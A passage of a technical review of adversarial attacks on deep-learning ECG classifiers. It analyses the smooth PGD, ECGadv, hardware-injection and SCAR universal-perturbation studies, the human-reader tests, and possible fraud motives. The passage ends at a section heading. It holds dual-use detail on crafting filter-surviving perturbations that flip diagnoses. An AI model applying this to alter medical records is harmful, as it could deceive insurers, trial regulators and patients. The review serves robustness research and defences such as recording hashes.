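Each value of $\theta$ therefore moves according to an average of the network's gradients over 19 neighbouring samples. Gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel out, while gradients that agree add up, so the attack tends to produce slow changes that still affect the network after smoothing.

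Smoothing keeps the perturbation within the budget, because an average of numbers between −10 and 10 also lies between −10 and 10. Plain PGD could in principle have found any of these smooth perturbations, so smoothing only restricts the attacker. An attacker who didn't need the perturbation to be smooth could do at least as much damage with the same budget.

This method, which Han and colleagues call smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP), became a common test for ECG defences. For example, *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) mentions SAP and PGD as attacks that earlier defences were built to resist. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) addressed the same problem in *ECGadv* by measuring how smooth the perturbation is.

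### How large is a budget of 10?

Han and colleagues give the budget as 10 without a unit. The data files supply one. The header of a recording in PhysioNet's *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* gives a gain of 1,000 units per millivolt, so one stored unit is one microvolt. The budget is therefore

$$\frac{10 \text{ units}}{1000 \text{ units/mV}} = 0.01 \text{ mV} = 10\ \mu\text{V},$$

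or a tenth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper.

This conversion assumes that the network received the stored values without rescaling, which is very likely. If each recording had first been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, a budget of 10 would have let the attacker hide the heartbeat completely.

The budget is about 1% of the height of a 1 mV QRS complex. P waves are much smaller, often around 0.1 mV, so the budget is about 10% of their height.

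Jia and Liao (2025) also cite 10 µV as a standard limit for imperceptible noise on ECGs, although they consider it too small for a universal perturbation and study larger ones that imitate disease. The limit is a weak guide to what readers will notice, because the shape of a perturbation can matter more than its amplitude. Han's two readers easily spotted the square waves left by plain PGD, which presumably had the same budget.

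### Three quarters of the diagnoses changed

The smoothed attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test ECGs that it had originally classified correctly, or roughly 550 out of 750, given about 850 test recordings and an accuracy of 0.88. The network's robust accuracy was therefore about 23%, well below the 60% that a program would score by labeling every recording "normal". The 23% is an upper limit because it comes from a single attack with one choice of settings.

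In two examples from Han and colleagues, the network correctly classified a normal rhythm with 99% confidence and AF with 100% confidence. After the attack, it classified the normal rhythm as AF and the AF as normal, both with 100% confidence.

The 74% combines all four classes, even though the errors have very different consequences. If the test set had the same mix of classes as the full collection, it contained only about 76 AF recordings, and the rate of missed AF could be much higher or lower than the overall rate.

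Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) later published the study in *Nature Medicine* as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. The main results seem to have stayed the same, since a Medical Xpress news report, *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), repeats both the 74% and the 1.4% of pairs that doctors thought had changed class. The report wrongly describes the 74% as the share of normal ECGs that the network mistook for AF. It also reproduces the journal's caption for the two examples, which gives the network's original confidence as 100% in both cases instead of 99% and 100%.

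### What the two doctors saw

Han and colleagues recruited two doctors, a board-certified medicine specialist and a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology, the branch of cardiology that deals with heart rhythm. The doctors took part in two tests.

To check validity, the doctors looked at 250 pairs, each an original ECG and its altered version, and judged whether the two belonged to the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%. The preprint also states that the network misdiagnosed 98.6% of the altered signals. This is the same result from the doctors' test, not a second and much higher success rate. The network had misclassified the altered signals, and the doctors thought that 98.6% of them had kept their class.

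To check whether the changes were noticeable, the doctors tried to pick out the altered ECG in each of 100 pairs made with plain PGD and 100 made with the smoothed attack. By guessing, they would be right about half the time.

| | Plain PGD | Smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both doctors | 95% | 62% |
| Medicine specialist | – | 59% |
| Electrophysiology specialist | – | 65% |

The difference between 95% and 62% is far too large to be a coincidence, so smoothing clearly made the changes harder for these two people to see. A simple model gives an idea of how much harder. Suppose a doctor either really notices the alteration, with probability $d$, or guesses. The share of correct answers is then

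$$d + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-d),$$

which gives $d$ = 90% for plain PGD and 24% for the smoothed attack. On this model, the doctors really noticed the smoothed perturbation in about a quarter of the pairs.

This doesn't fit the journal abstract, which calls the examples "invisible to human expert evaluation". With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the electrophysiologist's score is about 56% to 74%, which excludes 50%, the score expected from guessing. The other doctor's interval is about 49% to 69%, which just includes it. The 6-point gap between them could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the electrophysiologist was better at the task.

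*GenECG*, a project that creates synthetic images of ECG printouts, applied a stricter standard. It asked healthcare professionals to tell its images from real ones, and they were right 63.9% of the time in the first round and 59.8% in the second. The researchers treated both results as evidence that people could tell the difference and improved the images until accuracy fell to 53.3%, with a confidence interval from 48.6% to 58.1%. By that standard, Han's smoothed examples were still distinguishable.

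Adding more pairs would narrow the range for each of the two doctors, but measuring how much doctors differ from one another would require more doctors, and even three is few. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists sorted 50 ECGs into real and generated, and scored 52%, 44% and 44%. These scores are consistent with guessing, but with only 50 ECGs, each score could be off by about 14 points, so the test could have missed a modest ability to tell real ECGs from generated ones.

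The doctors also saw the original ECG beside the altered version, which makes a small change easier to find. A doctor at work has no clean copy for comparison, so the 62% may overstate how often an attack would arouse suspicion in practice. *MedalCare-XL*, a collection of simulated ECGs, used a more realistic arrangement, showing 50 measured and 50 simulated recordings as they would appear on a clinic's chart paper.

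The side-by-side format is less suitable for testing validity, because someone shown two nearly identical traces may answer "same class" without working out what the class is. A stricter test would have doctors diagnose each trace separately, without knowing which had been altered, and measure how often their diagnoses of the original and altered versions agreed. Because experts disagree about many of these recordings anyway, the test would also need to show doctors the same unaltered trace twice and measure how often their diagnosis changed without any attack.

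Still, a smooth change of at most a tenth of a millimetre is unlikely to turn many normal rhythms into AF. The doctors' answers support this, so most of the 74% are probably real errors by the network. The most likely exceptions are in the noisy class, since even the original experts struggled to decide which recordings belonged in it.

### Are these examples rare?

Han and colleagues tested in three ways whether an adversarial example is just a single combination of 9,000 voltages that happens to fool the network. If it were, even the slightest change to those voltages would stop it from working.

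They took one adversarial ECG and added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 µV to every sample. They then smoothed the combined perturbation with the same five kernels and clipped it to the budget. They did this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every new signal. Across the test set, adding noise could still produce adversarial examples for 87.6% of the ECGs that the attack had succeeded on.

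Where two of the 1,000 signals crossed, Han and colleagues also joined the part of one before the crossing to the part of the other after it. The two signals have the same voltage at that point, so the join leaves no visible jump. The network misclassified all of these hybrids too.

Finally, they used the highest and lowest voltages among the 1,000 signals at each moment to define a band around the original ECG. They then created 1,000 new signals, each time picking a random voltage within the band for every sample and smoothing the result. All of these signals also fooled the network.

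These experiments show that the adversarial example is part of a region of similar signals that the network gets wrong. The size of that region is less clear. Smoothing reduces the standard deviation of the random noise from 5 µV to about 1.5 µV, so the new signals stay fairly close to the original attack. Random noise can also be expected to leave most attacks intact, because its effects on the network mostly cancel out.

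Han and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not rare, which is true in the sense that each one they tested closely had many others nearby. But all three experiments started from a perturbation computed with full knowledge of the network, so they don't show that ordinary electrical noise often produces adversarial examples by accident. To estimate that risk, researchers would have to add realistic noise to the original recordings and count how often the diagnosis changed.

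The results mean that an attacker's perturbation doesn't have to be exact. The attacker still needs the network's parameters and a way to alter the recording before the network classifies it. Medical Xpress reports that the researchers thought a hacker would struggle to repeat the attack on a real device. Someone with access to stored files would find it easier, and Han and colleagues suggest that such a person might want to bias a clinical trial or support a false insurance claim. They recommend systems that can certify that nobody has changed a recording since the device made it.

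### Why people are harder to fool

Han and colleagues think people withstand these attacks because they read ECGs by their coarser features, such as the R-R interval (the time between the peaks of successive QRS complexes) and the shape of the P wave. Small perturbations hardly affect these features, which also reflect what the heart is physically doing.

A rough calculation supports this for the R-R interval. If we treat the QRS complex as a triangle 1 mV high and a tenth of a second wide, sampled 300 times a second, the voltage falls by about 67 µV from the peak to the next sample. The attacker can lower the peak by 10 µV and raise the next sample by 10 µV, which closes only 20 µV of the gap, so the peak stays where it is. Real peaks are rounder and might move by one or two samples (3 to 7 milliseconds). At 75 beats a minute the interval is 800 milliseconds, so a regular rhythm would still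 look regular.

P waves are more vulnerable, but a 10 µV change is too small to erase a 100 µV wave or create a convincing one in a patient with AF. A reader who checked for P waves and regular beats would therefore reach the same diagnosis before and after the attack. The network's diagnosis changed, so it must have depended at least partly on finer details of the signal.

Han and colleagues suggest training networks to rely on coarser features, or combining them with the measurements that cardiologists already use. Older AF detectors give some idea of what this would involve. According to PhysioNet, programs that measure the timing of QRS peaks work well on noisy recordings because the peaks are so tall, while programs that look for P waves tend to be much less reliable. A classifier that used only R-R intervals would probably resist a 10 µV attack but mistake some other rhythm disorders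 for AF, since many of them also make the heartbeat irregular.

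## ECGadv and attacks on live recordings

Han and colleagues hid their perturbations by smoothing them with a fixed set of kernels. Chen and colleagues instead defined a measure of how noticeable a change to a curve is, and designed their attack, ECGadv, to minimize it. They also asked whether someone could disturb an ECG while the device was still recording it.

In ECGadv's first scenario, the attacker can edit the digital file. The attacker might be a cardiologist trying to get a claim past an insurer's checking software, or a hacker who intercepts recordings sent from a home monitor to an online diagnosis service. The attack is white-box and targeted.

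Chen and colleagues attacked a 34-layer network, a public copy of an arrhythmia classifier whose designers had not released the original. The network sorts the PhysioNet recordings from Han's study into the same four classes. The researchers attacked only recordings that it had classified correctly.

### Why the ℓ2 norm misjudges a curve

In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues took a list of numbers between −1 and 1 and changed a few of them by 0.1. The change was hard to see when they drew both lists as strips of grey, but it stood out when they drew them as curves. This is because viewers see a curve as a shape rather than a set of shades, so they notice even a small kink.

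The ℓ2 norm doesn't measure how jagged a perturbation is, because it sums the squared changes regardless of their order. The perturbations (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) both have a squared ℓ2 norm of 6, but on an ECG the first would look like a step and the second like a saw blade.

Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people ranked curves by how similar they looked. These rankings were closer to those from dynamic time warping, which compares shapes, than to those from straight-line distance.

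### Dynamic time warping and its cost

Straight-line distance compares two curves at each sample position. If the curves have the same spike one sample apart, the spike counts as two errors, so the squared distance between (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) is 2.

Dynamic time warping lets a sample on one curve match one or more samples on the other, as long as the matches stay in order. It finds the matching with the smallest total difference. In the example, the two spikes match each other and the zeros match zeros, so the distance is 0.

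The calculation fills in a table. If $D(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of matching the first $i$ samples of curve $a$ to the first $j$ samples of curve $b$, then

$$D(i,j) = (a_i - b_j)^2 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

The entry in the last corner is the distance. A 30-second ECG has 9,000 samples, so the table has 81 million entries. Each entry depends on its neighbours, so a graphics processor can't easily speed up the work by calculating many at once.

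The minimum in the DTW formula also has no usable gradient at some points. Chen and colleagues therefore tried Soft-DTW, which replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation but needs a table just as large. Each attack step took 12.28 seconds of processor time with Soft-DTW, compared with 0.05 seconds with the ℓ2 norm.

An attack needs hundreds of steps. At 300 steps, altering one ECG would take about an hour with Soft-DTW and 15 seconds with the ℓ2 norm. Chen and colleagues wanted 600 examples for each measure in their test on people. Making them with Soft-DTW would have taken more than three weeks on one such machine, and they left it out of the test. In the one example they show, Soft-DTW left suspicious spikes in the trace, though milder ones than the ℓ2 norm did.

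Speed aside, dynamic time warping is a doubtful measure for comparing heart rhythms because it discounts differences in timing, and irregular timing is one of the two main signs of AF. The measured distance between a regular and an irregular rhythm made of identical beats could be close to zero.

### The smoothness measure

Chen and colleagues replaced dynamic time warping with a much simpler calculation. They take the difference between each value of the perturbation and the one before it, and then the variance of those differences:

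$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}), \qquad i = 2, \dots, n .$$

A low value means the perturbation changes at a steady rate. Calculating the measure takes one pass through the samples, so it took 0.05 seconds per step, the same as the ℓ2 norm. The measure is 0.64 for the step above and 3.84 for the saw blade, which agrees with how they look.

Two other short sequences show where the measure goes wrong:

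| Perturbation | Successive differences | Smoothness measure | Squared ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ramp: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 30 |

The measure is zero whenever all the differences are equal, which is true of any straight line, however steep. A ramp therefore has a value of zero, even though adding it to an ECG makes the trace slope across the page. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that a value of zero means the perturbation is constant and the altered ECG has exactly the same shape as the original.

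Slow drift therefore incurs almost no penalty. A wave that swings 1 mV either side of the baseline every four seconds, roughly the pace of breathing, has a smoothness value of about 14 squared microvolts. A perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 µV at every sample has a value of 400, although its amplitude is a hundred times smaller.

This is less harmful than it sounds, because doctors are used to baseline wander and ignore it. Chen and colleagues also kept the mean of the altered ECG at 0 and its variance at 1, so that the network's own rescaling would not remove the perturbation. This rules out a constant shift and limits the size of any drift.

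A more serious problem is that smooth changes can carry medical meaning. If an attacker adds a rounded bump of 100 µV, about the size of a P wave, before every beat at 75 beats a minute, the smoothness value is only about 7, less than a fiftieth of the value for the fast alternation. An attacker could use such bumps to draw false P waves on the trace of a patient with AF. The measure gives some indication of whether a change looks artificial, but it doesn't protect against changes that alter the correct diagnosis.

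### Finding the perturbation

The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; d(\delta) + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\Big),$$

where $d$ is the chosen measure, $z_i$ is the network's logit for class $i$, $t$ is the target class and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the target's logit is 1.2 and the highest of the others is 3.0, the second term is 1.8 times $c$. It falls to zero once the target catches up with the highest of the other logits, and from then on the attack only has to make the perturbation less noticeable.

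Chen and colleagues compared three versions of $d$: the squared ℓ2 norm, the smoothness measure, and the smoothness measure plus 0.01 times the squared ℓ2 norm. The last version penalizes size slightly, but the ramp still scores lower than the spike, at 0.30 compared with 0.51.

ECGadv tested each version of its attack on 1,300 recordings, aiming for each of the three wrong labels in turn, for a total of 3,900 attacks per version. Going by the published percentages, the ℓ2 version failed 31 times, the smoothness version once and the combined version never.

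These rates are not directly comparable to the much lower 74% that Han and colleagues reported, because Han's perturbations could not exceed 10 µV, while ECGadv can make the perturbation as large as the target label requires. Chen and colleagues do not report how large the perturbations became. Without a limit, a success rate near 100% is expected, so how the altered traces looked is more informative.

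In Chen and colleagues' example, the network mistook AF for a normal rhythm in every version. The ℓ2 version had small consecutive peaks, which they call almost impossible in a heart rhythm. The smoothness version had gentler transitions.

### What the participants and cardiologists saw

For the larger of the two tests on people, Chen and colleagues recruited 57 participants without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each trial showed an original ECG and two altered versions made with different measures, and the participant chose the version that looked closer to the original. Each pair of measures had 600 trials, and five participants answered each trial, which gives 9,000 judgements in all.

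| Comparison | First measure won | Second measure won |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness against ℓ2 | 81.34% | 18.66% |
| Combined against ℓ2 | 84% | 16% |
| Smoothness against combined | 59.67% | 40.33% |

A measure won a trial if at least three of the five participants chose it, so 81.34% is the share of trials in which most participants chose the smooth version. The smooth version got four or five votes in 58.67% of trials, three in 22.67%, two in 8.66%, and one or none in 10%. It therefore received between 64% and 78% of the individual votes, which is lower than 81.34% but still a clear preference.

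Chen and colleagues conclude that most people find the smooth perturbations "more imperceptible", but the participants only judged which of two altered curves was closer to the original. They could do that easily even if both curves were plainly different from it.

In the other test, Chen and colleagues took 12 recordings (six normal, three with AF and three with another rhythm) and made three altered versions of each, one per measure. They shuffled all 48 traces and asked three cardiologists to each sort every trace into one of the four classes.

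The three cardiologists agreed with the official labels on the original traces, except that one of them classified one case of AF as another rhythm. All three gave every altered trace the same class as its original.

This is a better test of validity than Han's side-by-side comparison, but it used only 12 recordings per measure. None changed class, though the true share of invalid examples could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level.

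The test also found no difference between the measures, as cardiologists gave the original diagnosis just as reliably for the ℓ2 versions, with their small, physiologically impossible peaks, as for the smooth ones. They had relied on the intervals between the tall peaks, and most of the perturbation was in the troughs. They noticed some of it but attributed it to instrument noise.

### Which question to ask a reader

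"Cardiologists could not tell the difference" can describe several quite different experiments. The two ECG studies put four questions to people:

| Question | What the answer measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which class is this trace? | Validity | Chen: no altered trace changed class |
| Are these two traces in the same class? | Validity, less strictly | Han: yes for 98.6% of pairs |
| Which altered trace is closer to the original? | Relative similarity | Chen: smooth beat ℓ2 in 81.34% of trials |
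| Which trace in this pair is altered? | Imperceptibility | Han: 62% correct, with 50% expected from guessing |

The cardiologists who noticed a change and blamed the instrument still gave the right diagnosis. Their answers suggest that the perturbations were valid and, informally, that they looked natural, but also that they were perceptible.

Only the last question tests whether a change is invisible, and Chen and colleagues did not ask it. They also did not ask the cardiologists directly whether a trace looked suspicious, although they gave that as their reason for inviting them. That question would be the most relevant one for an insurer's auditor, who sees one trace and no clean copy. Researchers could test this by mixing altered traces with ordinary noisy ones and asking readers which they would send back for a new recording.

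### A simulated attack on a live signal

An attacker without access to the file would have to disturb the signal on its way into the device. Earlier researchers had shown that weak electromagnetic signals could corrupt the readings of cardiac devices, but they had not tried to control a classifier's output. Chen and colleagues lacked the equipment for a physical test, so they simulated the main difficulties of such an attack in software.

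The attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts, so the perturbation will be out of step with the heartbeat. The device filters its input, which may remove part of the perturbation. The attacker must also prepare the perturbation in advance on another ECG, because the patient's signal hasn't been recorded yet.

To deal with the timing, Chen and colleagues used a technique called expectation over transformation. Instead of optimising the perturbation for one position, the attack optimises its average effect over many random shifts:

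$$\min\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[d_s\big] + c \cdot \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[-\log P_s(t)\big].$$

Here $s$ is a random shift, $d_s$ is the distance between the shifted original and the shifted altered ECG, and $P_s(t)$ is the network's probability for the target class after that shift. At each step, the program draws a few shifts and averages the gradients.

The attack removes frequencies below 0.05 Hz and those of mains hum from the perturbation, so that what remains should pass through the device's filters. Chen and colleagues set a minimum size for the perturbation as well as a maximum, reasoning that a larger one would work under more shifts and on more patients.

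Ten perturbations were built for each pair of original and target class, each from a single recording. Each perturbation was passed through one of two filters, then added to 100 randomly chosen recordings of the same original class at 200 random shifts. The average success rate for each pair of classes ranged from 97.45% to 100%, and was lowest for getting noise classified as a normal rhythm.

So one perturbation, built on one person's ECG, worked on nearly everyone else's in the same class, but it had to be long. The main test used 30-second perturbations, and in most cases success fell sharply as Chen and colleagues shortened them towards 5 seconds. The exceptions were attacks targeting "other rhythm", a class that probably covers a wide range of signals. Attacks targeting AF declined more slowly than the rest, perhaps because a short stretch of AF is enough to give a whole recording that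 label.

ECGadv did not test the live perturbations on people. The cardiologists and Mechanical Turk participants saw only perturbations from the first scenario, which the attack had made as unobtrusive as possible. The live perturbations had a minimum size, so the earlier results with readers do not apply to them.

The simulated filters were also milder than those in many monitors. They let through slow changes, such as the breathing-paced drift described above, and the smoothness measure hardly penalises these changes.

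### The hardware test

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues tried an attack on a person's ECG during recording. They describe it as the first physical test of adversarial examples for ECGs.

They attacked a different kind of classifier, in which software first cuts the ECG into single heartbeats and a network then sorts each beat into one of five classes. The network has an accuracy of 93.4%. The two classes relevant here are premature beats that start in or near the atria (S beats) and premature beats that start in the ventricles (V beats).

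Cutting the signal into beats makes the attack harder, because the software can count a large perturbation as a heartbeat, and the trace then starts to look wrong. Ono and colleagues therefore wanted perturbations that were as low in amplitude as possible, shorter than one heartbeat, and effective on any beat at any position. They called these "adversarial beats".

Their program lowered the permitted height step by step while the attack still reached a chosen success rate. For the S class they set this rate at 65%, and the finished perturbation succeeded on 65.4% of beats in simulation, so that result mostly reflects where they chose to stop. For the V class they had to accept a lower rate, 56.2%, to keep the height reasonable.

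Even so, the perturbations were large. The S version reached 19% of the heartbeat's height and the V version 40%. For a beat 1 mV tall, that is about 2 mm and 4 mm on standard ECG paper, compared with a tenth of a millimetre for Han's budget. Ono and colleagues accept that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious.

For the physical test, the researchers wired a signal source into the recording equipment and added the perturbation to one healthy volunteer's ECG, in time with the heartbeat. They made ten recordings with each version, with 40 injections per recording, and ten with no injections. Every recording lasted two minutes.

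At the simulated success rates, the 40 injections should have produced about 26 false S beats or 22 false V beats. The actual increase was about 5 S beats and 3 V beats.

| | Chen, simulated | Ono, simulated | Ono, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network labels | A recording of about 30 seconds | One heartbeat | One heartbeat |
| Length of perturbation | 30 seconds | Less than a heartbeat | Less than a heartbeat |
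| Frequencies that pass the filter | Above 0.05 Hz, except mains hum | 0.5 to 50 Hz | 0.5 to 50 Hz |
| Success | 97.45% to 100% | 65.4% (S), 56.2% (V) | About 5 in 40 (S), 3 in 40 (V) |

The move from software to hardware explains only part of the fall from 97% to about 10%. Much of the fall had already happened in Ono's own simulation, which used a shorter perturbation, a narrower filter and a different classifier. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because the network and perturbations were the same. On hardware, the success rate fell to between an eighth and a fifth of its simulated level.

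Part of this remaining fall may have occurred because the volunteer had only normal beats, while the simulation included all five classes. Ono and colleagues mention electrical noise and imprecise scaling of the perturbation to the length of each beat as possible causes. A perturbation that landed on a tall peak also changed the height of the whole beat, which could distort the network's input in ways the simulation had not covered.

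Another reason the S result is hard to interpret is that, with no attack, the network labelled an average of 11.6 of the volunteer's roughly 150 normal beats as S. At that rate, a healthy person wearing the device would collect nearly 350 false S beats an hour, so a clinic could hardly act on such beats without having someone look at them. The attack raised the average to about 16. The V result is smaller but easier to interpret, because the network reported no V beats in the recordings without injections.

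Ono and colleagues argue that a few successes would be enough, because a doctor may prescribe medication after seeing three or four S beats in a row. But scattered successes rarely form such a run. If the 40 injections had hit successive beats, each with a one-in-eight chance of success, three in a row would have occurred in about 6% of the two-minute recordings. An attacker with hours of access would eventually produce three in a row, but would also leave hours of visibly odd traces.

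The experiment shows that a perturbation can survive real electronics. It used a wired connection, full knowledge of the network and a single volunteer, so it provides little evidence about attacks from a distance or by an outsider.

### Who would alter an ECG, and why

Researchers mention money most often as the motive for attacks. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes how American insurers already use software to check claims, while doctors and hospitals already shape their claims to pass these checks. One common practice is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided. The paper puts the total cost of medical fraud at $250 billion.

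They expect an arms race. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a classifier labels the photograph as melanoma. A dishonest doctor might first send in a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. If the insurer begins to check that the photograph belongs to the patient, the doctor could then alter the patient's own photograph so that the classifier labels it as melanoma.

Chen and colleagues point out that an ECG is distinctive enough to identify its owner, so an insurer could catch a swapped recording by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. A slightly altered version of the patient's own recording would still match them.

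Some of the same researchers attacked medical classifiers in an earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018). They trained networks to detect eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, with accuracies of 88% to 95%. PGD lowered all three to 0%. When they built the perturbations on a separately trained network of the same design, accuracy fell to 0.01% for eye disease, 15.1% for collapsed lungs and 37.9% for melanoma. An attacker may therefore not need inside knowledge of the exact model to attack stored images, though nobody has shown this for an ECG attack through hardware.

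The preprint also explains that fraud could be hard to prove with medical data because specialists often disagree about borderline cases. An attacker who altered only those cases could claim that the classifier's decision was reasonable. The disputed labels in the PhysioNet collection suggest that borderline ECGs are common.

Drug trials provide another motive. If a regulator accepted a classifier's reading of wearable-monitor data as evidence that a treatment works, the company running the trial could alter the recordings made after treatment. Finlayson and colleagues imagine someone with a more sympathetic motive, a doctor who is sure that a patient needs a painkiller and words the record so that an insurer's algorithm will approve the drug.

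Ono and colleagues considered who might attack an ECG monitor. A patient might hide an arrhythmia to avoid the cost of treatment, hospital staff might fake one to bill for more care, and a manufacturer could build the attack into the device. Insurers and pharmacies could also benefit, but they rarely have access to the equipment and would need an accomplice. Ono and colleagues consider hospital staff the most plausible attackers, since they may have both access to the device and inside information about the classifier.

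Hospital staff also have much easier ways to cheat. Someone trusted to record a diagnosis can simply write down a false one.

### Documented cases

The known frauds worked this way. *Westlake cardiologist sentenced to 20 years in prison for overbilling Medicare* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, 2015) describes a heart specialist who recorded false stress-test results and symptoms to justify procedures that his patients did not need. He did not have to deceive an algorithm. Between 2006 and 2012, he overbilled insurers by about $29 million, of which they paid about $5.7 million.

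In one disputed case, French inspectors reported that staff at GVK Biosciences, a company in Hyderabad that ran trials of generic medicines, had manipulated ECGs over at least five years. The European Medicines Agency (2015), in *GVK Biosciences*, reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that the site had studied. After a re-examination, the agency still recommended suspending about 700 of them, although it had found no evidence that any were harmful or ineffective.

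GVK BIO described the French inspectors' finding as the duplication, in nine studies, of ECGs taken when volunteers checked out. The inspectors believed that one person's ECG had been passed off as another's, which is the cruder kind of fraud that Finlayson and colleagues expect to come first.

GVK Biosciences rejected the finding, saying that independent cardiologists had found it difficult to conclude that the recordings came from the same volunteer. If experts can disagree about this, checking an ECG against a patient's earlier ones may be a weaker safeguard than Chen and colleagues assume, and a fraudster might have less need for adversarial examples.

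Neither case involved a perturbation computed to fool a classifier. In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that such attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of them worked, said that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant effect outside research. Both statements are more than seven years old and cover only attacks that people had detected.

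Such an attack would make sense mainly where software decides and a person might later inspect the record. For these cases, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the device immediately compute a fingerprint, or hash, of every recording it makes. Changing even one sample would change the fingerprint, so an investigator could tell that someone had edited the file. This would expose the file-editing attacks of Han and Chen but not Ono's, because there the perturbation enters before the device stores anything, so the fingerprint would match the altered signal.

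## A universal perturbation that imitates a heart attack

In the live attacks that Chen and Ono studied, the attacker had to prepare a perturbation before seeing the signal it would disturb. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that an attacker can add to many different inputs. In a December 2025 preprint, Jia and Liao looked for one for 12-lead ECGs and named their method SCAR (Semantic Cardiac Adversarial Representation).

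Jia and Liao argue that doctors easily dismiss the usual "invisible" perturbations as technical faults, so they wanted a change that a doctor would see and take for disease. They report that SCAR makes a network diagnose a heart attack (myocardial infarction) by adding raised ST segments, one of the main signs of a heart attack, to the trace. But if the trace does show those signs, it is doubtful whether the network has made a mistake.

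### Universal perturbations of images

The idea comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which studied photographs. The paper's program starts with a perturbation $v$ of zero and goes through a set of images one at a time. If $v$ doesn't yet change the network's answer for an image, the program finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to $v$, and shrinks the result to fit the size limit. After several passes, $v$ changes the network's answer for most of the images.

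They measured success by the fooling rate, the share of images for which

$$f(x+v) \neq f(x).$$

This counts any change of answer, even when the original answer was wrong, so it isn't quite the same as an attack success rate on correctly classified inputs.

With perturbations limited to 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the fooling rate on new ImageNet photographs was between 77.8% and 93.7% for six networks. Each perturbation had a lower fooling rate on the other five networks, between 39% and 74%.

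According to Jia and Liao, ECGs are a harder case because heartbeats differ so much from person to person. They found that a universal perturbation needs a far higher amplitude limit than the 10 µV that Han and colleagues allowed for attacks on individual recordings.

### What SCAR may change

A standard twelve-lead ECG has six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) from electrodes on the arms and legs, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) from electrodes across the chest. SCAR may change the limb leads and V1 by up to 0.1 mV, and V2 to V6 by up to 0.2 mV. These limits are 1 mm and 2 mm on ECG paper, and are ten and twenty times Han's budget.

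The perturbation must also stay below 15 Hz, and the program smooths it over 25 samples, or about 50 milliseconds. These rules exclude the square corners and fast ripples that reveal a plain PGD attack, but allow slower shapes. Half a cycle of a 5 Hz wave, for example, lasts 100 milliseconds, about as long as an ST segment, and a simple 50-millisecond average would reduce the wave's height by only about 10%.

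SCAR applies these limits at every step of the search. Jia and Liao compared it with a baseline that builds a universal perturbation in much the same way as Moosavi-Dezfooli's program and filters it only at the end. If $R$ stands for all the smoothing, filtering and clipping, $J$ for the network's average loss over the training recordings, and $g^t$ for the direction that raises this loss at step $t$, the two methods are roughly

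$$v_{\text{baseline}} = R\big(\arg\max_v J(v)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^{t+1}_{\text{SCAR}} = R\big(v^t + \alpha g^t\big).$$

The order matters because a network may react mainly to changes that a later filter removes, which is why Han's group smoothed during the search. Suppose 0.1 mV of fast ripple lowers the score for the correct diagnosis by 5 points, while 0.1 mV of slow wave lowers it by 1 point. An unrestricted search would use the whole allowed amplitude for ripple, and the filter would then remove it, leaving no effect. If the search filters at every step, ripple doesn't lower the score, so the search soon shifts to the slow wave.

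Ono and colleagues also allowed for filtering during their search, by adding a penalty for any frequencies that the recorder's filter would block.

### How often it worked

The table gives the fooling rates that Jia and Liao report. The source network is the one on which they built the perturbations.

| Network | SCAR | Filtered baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Source network | 82.46% | 80.27% |
| ResNet | 58.09% | 16.60% |
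| Hybrid transformer | 30.95% | 34.78% |

On two other collections of ECGs, SCAR's fooling rate was between 29% and 35%.

The case for limiting every step is weaker than it appears in the abstract. The baseline's performance collapsed to about 16% only on the ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, though Jia and Liao write in the abstract that this happens on "transfer tasks". On the hybrid transformer, which combines convolution with attention, a method for relating distant parts of the signal, the baseline did slightly better than SCAR.

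The baseline also did surprisingly well on the source network, fooling it 80% of the time even after late filtering. Most of its effect there must have come from slow changes that survived the filter. SCAR therefore has a clear advantage on only one network, and it would take tests on several more to show whether that is typical.

Fooling rates of around 30% are hard to interpret without a comparison. A change of 0.2 mV is big enough to alter some diagnoses by chance, so the natural control is a random smooth wave within the same limits. If such a wave changed 20% of the diagnoses, a fooling rate of 31% would be weak evidence that the attack is effective.

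### Why so many answers were "infarction"

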